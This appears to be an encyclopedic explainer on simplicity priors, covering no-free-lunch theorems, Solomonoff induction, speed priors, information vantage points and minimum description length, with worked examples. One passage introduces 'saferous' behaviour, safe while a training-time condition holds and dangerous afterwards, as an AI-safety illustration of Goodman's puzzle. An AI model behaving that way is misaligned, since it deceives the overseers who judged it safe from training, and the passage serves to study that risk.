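# Occam's razor and information-theoretic priors as explanations of how learners generalise

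## Why data alone do not settle the extrapolation

Generalisation, in statistics and machine learning, means getting new cases right after learning from old ones. A learner (a person, a statistical procedure, or a neural network in training) receives a finite set of examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and settles on a function that matches them. The function's outputs for all other inputs are its extrapolation. The examples never determine the extrapolation, because many functions agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere. The choice between these functions therefore depends on something about the learner.

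Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to make it exact by measuring simplicity as the length of a description in bits. Their versions range from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prior, which gives more weight to predictions produced by shorter computer programs, to current work on the weights of trained neural networks. All of them respond to the difficulty that data alone do not settle how to extrapolate, which a small example can show.

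### Three observations modulo 19

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a learning problem in which every possibility can be counted. The inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19, as the hours on a clock do at 12. A learner sees that an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it takes 0.

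Sixteen inputs remain unseen and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. For each value from 0 to 18, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions map 0 to that value.

Most people would still guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19).

The product vanishes at the three observed points, so f₂ fits just as well, and it gives 9 at 0.

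The flexibility of cubics is some reason to distrust them. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and those that fit the data all have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). As c runs from 0 to 18, the value at 0 takes each of the nineteen possibilities once, so someone who will accept any cubic has learned nothing about the value at 0. There are only 361 straight lines, and just one of them fits. Statistical learning theory partly supports this distrust of flexible classes. If a class of functions has low capacity, meaning little ability to fit arbitrary labels, its members tend to do about as well on new data as on the training data.

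But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, which Ebtekar and colleagues construct by adding x³ − 4x² to every straight line. It is the only member of that class that fits the data. In both classes, two of the observations pick out a single function and the third serves as a check, which f₁ and f₂ both pass. The guarantees for small classes require choosing the class before seeing the data, so one can fairly object that the second class was chosen afterwards. That objection concerns only the timing. If someone had started from the second class for reasons of their own, their position would be formally the same as that of someone who started from straight lines, and they would be right if the true function is f₂.

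Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule in general. The function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten is easy to state, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

### No free lunch

Consider any finite problem with n inputs and k possible outputs, where the learner has observed the function at m of the inputs and m is smaller than n. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the observations, because each of the n − m unseen inputs can have any of the k outputs. At any one unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output, because fixing the output there leaves n − m − 1 inputs free.

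If there are k possible outputs, any guess at an unseen input is right for 1/k of the functions that fit the training data. Cleverer processing of the data cannot help, because all these functions produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same guess whichever one is true. A Bayesian who starts with equal probability on every function still gives probability 1/k to each output at the next unseen input, however many values she has seen.

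David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published theorems of this kind in the 1990s, now known as "no free lunch" theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who predicts, on three successive mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. A rule that predicts the past will continue therefore has the same overall record as one that predicts the opposite. Wolpert counts errors only on inputs outside the training data because, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a learner's ability to reproduce its own training set is typically not of interest and could distort the comparison.

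How worrying this is depends largely on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, object that weighting all functions equally assumes a world in which no observation bears on any other, so learning is impossible from the start. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, insists that the theorems are not limited to the uniform case, since there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" under which algorithm A beats algorithm B as the other way round. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, responding to the same argument in his earlier papers, say that it weights priors equally just as the first argument weighted functions equally, so the same objection applies. Their answer seems right, and it defeats the claim that all learners are equally good.

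A learner needs assumptions even if we do not average its performance over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorems that does not use this average. It says that every rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In the textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on some problem that another learner would solve without error.

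### Learning from past problems

Anyone who sees 4, 8 and 11 has already met thousands of rules, and may have found that the simple ones usually held. That experience might supply the missing assumption.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting result applies again when the learner has seen earlier problems. Suppose there are N problems and, to favour the learner, that it has seen every value of the first m functions. If the kⁿ possible functions are numbered, the series of problems is itself a function, from a position in the series to the number of the function at that position. The learner has observed this larger function at m positions and wants its next value. This is the original problem with N in place of n and kⁿ in place of k, so of all the series that agree with the past, an equal share continue with each possible function. After a thousand problems modulo 19 in which every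 function was a straight line, each of the 19¹⁹ functions still comes next in an equal share of the possible continuations.

Evolution does not remove the need for a prior bias, because selection can strengthen an existing bias towards some functions but cannot create one in a population where all functions are equally common. In the toy model of Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function and survives the day only if it gives the right output, which is always the input itself. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives day four, the rate expected by chance, because selection has removed the creatures that were wrong on the earlier inputs but left the rest evenly divided on every new input. If functions that simple mechanisms can compute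 were more common at the start, the survivors do better in this environment.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the past success of induction cannot justify induction, because that justification would itself be an induction (restated in Schurz 2023). Nelson Goodman added in the 1950s that even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we must still say in which respects, because any record contains many patterns and they continue in different ways. Ebtekar and colleagues apply Goodman's puzzle to AI safety with the invented word "saferous", which means safe as long as some condition holds and dangerous afterwards. If the condition holds throughout training, examples of safe behaviour are also examples of saferous behaviour, and a learner cannot distinguish the two from the data alone.

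### Restrictions and preferences

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two forms of inductive bias, following Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. A restriction bias excludes some functions altogether. For example, a learner that considers only straight lines will never return f₂, whatever data it sees. A preference bias keeps every function available and ranks them. For example, a learner that always chooses the lowest-degree polynomial through its data returns f₁ given the three observations, but would switch to f₂ if it then observed that 0 maps to 9.

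One can treat a restriction as an extreme preference that gives zero weight to whatever it rules out, but more data can correct only a mistaken preference. The learner needs extra examples to overturn it. Under a mistaken restriction, the learner underfits, meaning that it cannot match even the training data well, and more data only make the failure clearer.

The difference between the functions a learner excludes and those it prefers matters a great deal for neural networks. In a 2017 experiment cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. Networks that can fit random labels exclude very few functions, so when the same networks generalise well from real labels, the explanation has to lie mostly in which functions they prefer.

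### Codes and priors

Comparing preferences requires numbers, and information theory provides a unit, the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A string of L bits can distinguish 2ᴸ possibilities, so picking out one of N possibilities, all treated alike, takes log₂ N bits. Writing out a function modulo 19 value by value takes 19 × log₂ 19, or about 80.7 bits. Each observation provides about 4.25 bits, so about 68 are still missing after three observations.

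A code assigns a string of bits, its codeword, to every object in some collection. In a self-delimiting code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one stops. Any such code yields a prior, a probability distribution held before the data come in. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits until they spell a codeword, a particular codeword of length L turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so objects with shorter codewords are more probable. No two codewords can turn up on the same run of tosses, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

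A prior can also be converted into code lengths. An object of probability P gets a length L of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up, so an object of probability 1/8 gets three bits. The quantities 2⁻ᴸ then sum to at most 1, which is sufficient for a self-delimiting code with those lengths to exist. The rounding hardly matters for a long series of predictions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard result that one can encode a whole set of labels in the sum of log₂(1/p) over the labels, plus two bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to each correct label.

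A code can settle the example by using its first bit to indicate whether the function is a straight line. If it is, nine more bits are enough to identify which of the 361 lines. If not, 81 more bits list the function in full. The description of f₁ is then 10 bits long and that of f₂ is 82, so the prior makes f₁ 2⁷² times as probable as f₂. Applying Bayes' rule to the three observations, and counting all the 82-bit tables that also fit, gives a probability of about 0.945 that 0 goes to 0, compared with 1/19 under the uniform prior.

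But one could just as easily reserve the short codewords for the other class of 361. Then f₂ takes 10 bits and f₁ takes 82, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.945 that 0 goes to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude more generally that every prior defines a code in which the functions it favours have short codewords, so one can present any preference as a preference for simplicity. The rule "choose the simplest function" gives no prediction until someone specifies the code.

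Codes do let us test whether real problems look like draws from the uniform distribution. Under any fixed code, fewer than two in a million strings of a given length have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image and tabular datasets and added up the bits needed to encode the compressed network, the software that unpacks it, and the labels given the network's predictions. For most of the datasets, the total was well below what random labels would need, so those labels were not uniform noise. Goldblum and colleagues infer that real problems share enough structure for one general learner to handle many of them. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the finding, but they ask what the complexity is low relative to. They also point out that extrapolating from the datasets measured so far to the next one is again learning from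 past problems.

### Three demands on a law of generalisation

With a law of generalisation, someone who knows a learner and its training data could predict how the learner will extrapolate and explain why that extrapolation is likely to be correct. A law based on simplicity must meet three requirements.

Proponents of the law must fix their measure of simplicity before they see which function the learner chose or which one turned out to be true. If they could pick the code afterwards, they could make either f₁ or f₂ the simplest function that fits, and no outcome would count against the law.

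There must also be evidence that the learner follows the measure. A neural network's preferences are not specified explicitly, so researchers have to find out by experiment or proof whether training produces functions that are short by the stated measure more often than long ones that fit the data equally well. Good performance on new data does not establish this, since a learner may succeed through a different bias.

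There must also be a reason why following the measure gives right answers. A learner built on the second of the two codes above would follow its measure perfectly, but if the true function is f₁, it would confidently predict 9 where the answer is 0. This demand is the hardest to meet, and Sterkenburg and colleagues contend that nobody has yet met it for the simplicity of individual functions.

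## Weighting programs by their length

The two codes for functions modulo 19 gave opposite predictions because a person had decided which 361 functions would get the short codewords. Solomonoff tried to remove that decision in 1964. In his proposal, any program that a general-purpose computer can run counts as a description of the data if it prints the data, and shorter programs get more weight.

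### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The computer here is a universal Turing machine, an idealised machine with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print x. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop can print them and the program needs only about 20 bits to specify how many to print. A string's complexity is never much greater than its length, because a program can contain the string and print it. Printing a typical record of a million coin tosses takes a program about as long as the record itself. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) credits Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin with founding this theory independently in the 1960s.

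Prediction needs more than the single shortest program, because programs that agree on the data so far may print different things next. Suppose the machine reads its program one bit at a time from a series of fair coin tosses, and writes its output one bit at a time without ever erasing. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Like a codeword of the same length, a program p of L(p) bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾, so

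M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. (To avoid counting anything twice, a program ends at the last bit the machine had read when it finished printing x.) The shortest program usually has a large share of the total, though Peter Gács proved in 1983 that the whole sum can exceed that share by any factor.

The string x1 is x followed by a 1. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), which is the weight of the programs that print x and then 1, divided by the weight of all programs that print x. If the programs that print x have a total weight of 4/256, and those that then print 1 have a weight of 3/256, the prediction is 3/4. The probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more.

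### The regret bound

The main mathematical argument for this prior is a guarantee that applies to any mixture of predictors. Take a list of predictors and give predictor i a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Let νᵢ(x) be the product of the probabilities that predictor i gave to the successive bits of x. The mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) νᵢ(x),

and it predicts the next bit by the same division, ξ(x1)/ξ(x). As the data come in, this amounts to moving weight towards the predictors that have done well.

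Score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Log losses add up along a sequence, so predictor i loses −log₂ νᵢ(x) bits in total and the mixture loses −log₂ ξ(x). Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them, and in particular ξ(x) ≥ w(i) νᵢ(x). The mixture's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with predictor i, is therefore

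log₂ (νᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/w(i)).

The right-hand side does not depend on x. A program of 30 bits has weight 2⁻³⁰, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 30 bits, whether the sequence has a hundred bits or a billion. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.00003 bits each. If the program predicts every bit correctly with certainty, its loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 30 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true next bit a probability of a half or less, so this can happen at most 30 times.

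The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from, so an adversary could have chosen them. Solomonoff's prior, M, is a mixture of this kind. A string of coin tosses may begin with an interpreter for any other machine, and the probability of tossing that interpreter is the machine's weight in the mixture. M therefore has bounded regret against every computable predictor. If a computable random process produces the data, M's predictions also converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities.

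### No computable predictor is universal

No program can compute M. If we run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far, the total rises towards M(x). But a program that has printed nothing new for a billion steps may still print the rest of x later, so there is no way to know how close the total is to M(x). This is a form of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no general method can solve.

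No computable predictor can match this one, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of a half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But the procedure that produces the sequence is itself a program, only a little longer than the predictor's code, and it predicts the sequence with no loss. The predictor's regret relative to this program therefore grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding the program to the mixture does not help for long, because the same construction gives a sequence that the enlarged mixture predicts badly.

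Solomonoff's framework, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, deals with this by relaxing what counts as computable. An earlier example of this approach comes from ordinary functions. No program can list all the computable functions that always return an answer, because if f₁, f₂, f₃, … were such a list, the function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would be computable and would differ from every function on it. If we also allow programs that may run for ever without answering, a complete list is easy to make, and the argument fails because fᵢ(i) may have no value. Levin likewise allowed programs that may stop printing, and required only that their probabilities could be approximated from below. The enlarged class contains M, and M has bounded regret against everything in it.

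Sterkenburg argues that this does not escape Putnam's argument. We can approximate M(x) from below, but a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as both estimates rise. To prove that the predictions cannot be approximated from below, he supposes that they can. Someone could then print 1s until she saw the probability of another 1 pass one half, print a 0, and repeat the process forever. The probability must pass one half each time because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable. The resulting sequence is also computable, yet the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half just before every 0, so its predictions never converge on the right answers. That contradicts its proven reliability on computable sequences.

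Putnam's argument also applies to the wider class of predictors that can be approximated in the limit, because it can be repeated for machines given the answers to the halting problem. In practice, anyone using such a predictor has to decide when to stop refining the estimate. If the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is computable too, so it fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction.

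Constructing the sequence that defeats M would mean waiting for the slowest programs to finish, so no practical rival will exploit this weakness. Among halting Turing machines with only five internal states, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps, and there is a six-state machine whose running time is too large for ordinary notation. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that one can approximate M by sharing computing time among all programs, and that the result competes with any short, fast program with an overhead exponential in the program's length. But a bad sequence for a computable approximation is much easier to construct, and Putnam's theorem applies to the approximation in full.

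### Charging for running time

Since slow programs cause the trouble, one remedy is to penalise them, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" of 2002 does. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber justifies this prior by supposing that a deterministic machine with limited resources generates everything we observe. He postulates that the strings no method can compute within time t should have a combined probability of at most about 1/t.

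Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that simply divides each program's weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾ / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time now costs as much as one more bit of code. Suppose a 15-bit program needs 2²⁰ steps (about a million) to print the data, and a 20-bit program needs 2¹⁰ (about a thousand). Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter program by 32 to 1. The speed prior charges the first program 35 bits and the second 30, and favours the second by 32 to 1. Schmidhuber's original is the same up to a constant factor, except that it counts each program's length twice.

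The regret bound becomes weaker because running time grows with the data. If a 30-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits, the speed prior's loss is at most 30 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 70 bits after a million predictions. Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of n. For random sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, their variant has an extra loss of at most order √(n log n). They could not prove a comparable result for Schmidhuber's version.

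Both priors are computable, but neither is practical. The algorithms that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own. They also adapt Putnam's argument to show that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program could closely approximate either prior, the sequence that always contradicts the program's predictions would also be computable in polynomial time. But the prior makes few errors on such sequences, so a close approximation could not be wrong at every step. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk had already found a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its user must set limits on time and program length in advance, and it has no guarantee for sources beyond those limits.

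### Changing the language

So far the universal machine has been fixed, and choosing a machine also means choosing a programming language. Suppose a learner has seen 99 bits that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, ending in 0. Two rules that fit are plain alternation, which makes the next bit a 1, and alternation with every hundredth bit reversed, which makes it a 0. Suppose also that in the original language the shortest program for plain alternation is 8 bits long, the shortest for the rule with reversals is 20 bits long, and the other programs that fit are too long to matter. Plain alternation then has 2¹², or 4,096, times the weight of the rule with reversals, and the learner gives probability 0.9998 to a 1.

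Suppose a designer now extends the language with eight built-in routines, one of which prints the pattern with reversals. If a program begins with 0, the machine reads the rest in the original language. If it begins with 1, the next three bits select a routine. Plain alternation now takes 9 bits and the rule with reversals takes 4. The learner now favours the rule with reversals instead, by 32 to 1, and gives probability 0.97 to a 0, although the data are the same. Goodman's puzzle about which patterns to project therefore becomes a question about which routines the designer should build in.

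The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the complexities of x on the two machines differ by at most c bits. An interpreter for V, followed by V's shortest program for x, prints x on U. The complexity of x on U is therefore at most its complexity on V plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with U and V swapped. In the example, the extended language runs every old program with one extra bit. An interpreter that runs new programs in the old language must take at least 16 bits, since the old language needs 20 bits where the new one needs 4.

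Because c does not depend on x, the difference per bit of data approaches zero as the string grows. By the same reasoning, the total losses of two Solomonoff predictors on any sequence never differ by more than a constant. But learners have to predict from a finite amount of data, where the constant can determine which rule gets more weight. The two rules in the example differed by 12 bits in the original language, so with a constant of 16 bits, the theorem allows either one to be shorter in the other language.

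The constant can also be arbitrarily large, because interpreters can be of any length. Sterkenburg points out that the choice between two fixed machines matters less and less as the data grow, but that for fixed data we can choose two machines whose complexities for that data differ by any amount. The predictions of two Solomonoff predictors converge to each other with probability 1 on data from a computable source, but there are individual sequences on which they never do.

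### Bad universal machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how harmful a bad choice of universal prior can be. Their main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. It uses a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

For any computable policy, even a poor one, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure. As long as AIXI expects more than some tiny reward from following the policy, departing is not worth the risk. AIXI therefore never departs, so it never collects the evidence that would lower the probability of that environment. In a task that gives one point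 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right can limit AIXI to a score of one third, which is worse than guessing at random.

An ordinary sequence predictor recovers from a bad choice of language, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. The bad choice adds at most a bounded number of bits to its total loss, but that bound may still be too large to be useful at the scale that matters. Leike and Hutter note that if a machine has no programs shorter than m bits, Solomonoff's theory does not guarantee fewer than m errors, even on the simplest sequence.

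A natural choice of machine might exclude these cases. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. He found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then one has to choose the reference machine. This test is also quite permissive, because if the tiny reward in the dogmatic construction is one thousandth, the bad machine can run the reference machine's programs with ten extra bits.

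### Objections to the universal prior as an ideal

Advocates of Solomonoff's theory usually present M as an ideal that no one can compute but everyone should approximate. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this reply to incomputability conflicts with the standard reply to language dependence, which is that different universal priors converge with enough data. As Sterkenburg summarises the dilemma, two computable approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable source, so someone who answers the first objection with approximations cannot answer the second with convergence. Daniel Herrmann's 2020 paper criticises a related argument, the attempt to derive Occam's razor from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning.

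Sterkenburg's own objection is that simplicity doesn't explain why these priors are reliable. We get the same class of universal priors if we feed the machine bits from almost any other computable random source instead of fair coin tosses, even though a program's weight is then no longer 2 to the minus its length. The priors are reliable because they give some weight to every predictor in the class. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, since the regret bound above used only the fact that w(i) is positive. But for a learner with limited data, the size of w(i) matters just as much. Such a learner can tolerate a regret of 30 bits but not 30 million, so we still need to know which predictors should get the large weights, and the theory determines this only relative to a language.

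He also doubts that "approximate M" is useful advice. For any computable prediction method, however poor, one can design a universal machine on which the first stage of approximating M is running that method. Every such method therefore approximates some universal prior, so describing a method this way doesn't distinguish it from any other. The advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. A researcher who adds that one approximation is better than another in the short run is arguing for a particular inductive bias, and Sterkenburg thinks they should do so openly.

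### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper with these objections in mind. They ask which predictors a learner could actually obtain, rather than searching for an absolute measure of simplicity. They call these predictors accessible, borrowing from Schurz's work on induction. A rule may be accessible because it is simple, or because the learner already has software for it. A predictor with next year's sports results written into its code is not accessible, so a learner shouldn't be faulted for doing worse than it.

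We can measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that leads to it, given everything the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is one way to specify the play. A compressed file is a shorter way, if the learner has the software to unpack it. For someone who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Everything the learner starts with makes up her information vantage point.

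Formally, they give the universal machine a second input, an unlimited string q that it can consult at any time. One can think of q as a snapshot of the learner's files and the internet. M(x; q) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when its program comes from coin tosses and it has access to q. This is Solomonoff's prior, except that programs only need to be short given access to q. Adding to q indiscriminately would not help. If q contained every possible book, one of them would have next year's results, but the directions for finding it would be as long as the book itself.

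Let p be the complete code of a rival predictor, including any data stored in it. The information that p holds about x, beyond what is in q, is the number of bits that access to p would save in describing x:

I(p : x; q) = log₂ [M(x; p, q) / M(x; q)].

If describing x takes 6,000 bits given q alone and 5,900 bits given both p and q, then p contains 100 bits of information about x. The theorem is that, for any data x, the regret of M(x; q) against the rival is at most I(p : x; q) plus a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

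The proof starts from the fact that a universal machine with access to p can run p. M(x; p) is therefore at least a constant fraction of the probability that the rival gave to x. Giving the machine q as well can reduce the probability by at most a constant factor, since a program can ignore q. So the rival's probability for x is at most a constant times M(x; p, q). Dividing by M(x; q) and taking logarithms gives the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen it by subtracting the information that q holds about x beyond what is in p, since the learner may have useful files that the rival lacks.

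This bound counts only the information that the rival's description contains about the data x, whereas earlier bounds counted the description's whole length. If the rival's code includes a gigabyte of random digits unrelated to x, its description is about eight billion bits long, but the digits give it almost no advantage. If the code instead includes a thousand bits of the test data, they may give it an advantage of about a thousand bits.

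A second theorem limits how much information a learner can build into a code p about data she has not seen. If a procedure of r bits generates p, using q and unlimited random numbers, the expected information that p holds about x is at most r bits, plus a constant. Because of the bound's form, the chance of exceeding it by 20 bits is less than one in a million. Applying this to human engineers requires assuming that whatever happens in their heads is also a computation, an assumption Ebtekar and colleagues state explicitly.

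This partly answers the objection about language. The learner no longer picks a language freely, because q already includes the languages available to her, and using one takes only the few bits needed to point to it. The constant still depends on the reference machine, and a perverse choice of machine could make it enormous. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that people can agree on a machine for which the interpreters used in the proofs are short. That requires much less than agreeing on which hypotheses are simple.

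### What the theorem secures

Whatever the data turn out to be, the guarantee ensures that no predictor the learner could have built from what she had will beat M(x; q) by much in total log loss. M(x; q) can still predict badly if the data have no pattern that anyone in her position could find, but then every other predictor she could have built will do badly too. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that, for data from a computable random source, the expected excess loss over the best possible predictor is at most the complexity of the source given q. They put less weight on this result because what a learner knows places no limit on how complex the world is.

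Even when an accessible rival is right, the guarantee limits the learner's total loss, not her loss on any single prediction. In the example of the 99 alternating bits, suppose she gives each of the two languages a weight of one half. The rule with reversals has a short name in the extended language, which raises its weight so much that she gives a 1 a probability of only about 0.09. The two rules disagree only on this next bit. If it is 1, she is confidently wrong and loses about 3.5 bits, while a learner using the original language loses almost nothing. Her total loss over all 100 bits is still well within the bound, at about 8.4 bits compared with 8.0 for the other learner. She lost less on the first 99 bits because she expected alternation of one kind or the other more strongly.

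The choice of log loss matters too. Suppose the learner must instead guess the next bit and loses one point for each mistake. An adversary can then make every guess wrong by always choosing the bit that M(x; q) makes less likely. Consider two rivals that use no information about the data, one always guessing 0 and the other always guessing 1. One of them is right at least half the time, so after a million bits the learner has made at least 500,000 more mistakes than that rival. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the sequence depends on M itself, so it does not look like anything that would arise naturally.

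A learner's predictions depend on more than the information in her vantage point. Suppose she has seen a long run of zeros. If she treats what comes next as a continuation of the same sequence, the probability of a 1 falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If she stores the zeros in q and starts a new sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed level however long the run was. She has the same information in both cases, but the guarantee for the first approach compares her with rivals over the whole history, while the guarantee for the second covers only the new part. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend the first approach to anyone who wants to minimise total loss, so their recommendation depends on the learner's aim.

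The difficulty is even greater for a neural network. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might represent basic computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the learned weights for a trained one. These choices define different priors. Unless someone fixes q in advance, Sterkenburg's objection to talk of approximation applies here too, because a suitable q will make almost any network look like an approximation of M(x; q). To predict what a particular network will do with the hundredth bit, one would need to know its q and have evidence that training brings the network close to the corresponding prior, and the regret bound provides neither.

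## Description length and Bayesian evidence

No one can compute Solomonoff's prior, but in 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed a version of Occam's razor that people can apply to real data, the principle of minimum description length (MDL). Under MDL, we choose the model that gives the shortest total code for the model and the data together. As *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains, MDL avoids the halting problem by giving up the universal language. It uses a weaker formalism instead, such as a class of grammars or a family of probability distributions, in which we can compute the length of each description.

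### A hundred coin tosses

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, minimise the length of a two-part code, |H| + |D:H|. Here |H| is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis H, and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data D given H. For a neural network, |D:H| is the log loss that ordinary training already reduces, so MDL adds the |H| term.

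Suppose someone has to transmit the results of 100 coin tosses, 70 of which were heads. If she assumes the coin is fair, each toss takes one bit and she has nothing else to send, so the message is 100 bits long. If she assumes it lands heads with probability 0.7, each head takes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, and each tail takes 1.74 bits. The tosses then take 88.13 bits in total, but she also has to send the bias, because the receiver needs it to decode them.

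She doesn't need to send the bias very precisely. An estimate from n tosses is typically off by an amount on the order of 1/√n (here about 0.05), so only about √n values are worth distinguishing. Picking one of them takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits, which is 3.32 bits for 100 tosses and brings the total to 91.45. We can check this with an actual code that allows ten values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The best of these is 0.65, which gives a total of 92.26 bits. Allowing a thousand values would shorten the data part by less than one bit and lengthen the model part by 6.6 bits.

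With 55 heads the fitted coin needs 99.28 + 3.32 = 102.60 bits, so the fair coin gives the shorter code. As the number of heads rises from 50, the fitted coin first gives the shorter code at 61. The result also depends on the amount of data. If a thousand tosses give 550 heads, the fitted coin takes about 997.8 bits, fewer than the fair coin's 1,000, although the proportion of heads has not changed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build a theory of neural networks on this effect. The number of bits needed to describe a model is fixed, while the bits it saves grow in proportion to the data, so the shortest code moves from simple, rough models to complex, accurate ones as examples accumulate.

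A prequential code omits the separate description of the model. The sender and receiver agree on a rule that predicts each item from the ones before it, and the sender encodes each item using the probability the rule gave it. The total length is the sum of the log losses. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses. The first toss takes one bit to encode, and a second head after a first takes 0.58 bits. By the end of the sequence, the rule gives heads a probability close to 0.7.

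The total for 70 heads is 91.26 bits, whatever the order of the tosses. Someone who knew the best-fitting bias from the start would need 88.13 bits, and the extra 3.13 bits come from having to learn it. Prequential coding therefore lets us assign a length in bits to a model even when we have no good way to write the model down. Marty and colleagues use it to estimate this length for neural networks.

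| Code | 70 heads in 100 | 55 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Two-part code with fitted bias | 91.45 bits | 102.60 bits |
| Prequential code with Laplace's rule | 91.26 bits | 102.29 bits |

### Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

A Bayesian would compare the two coins by their evidence. The Bayesian evidence for a model, or marginal likelihood, is the probability it gives the data when we average over its prior on parameters:

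p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

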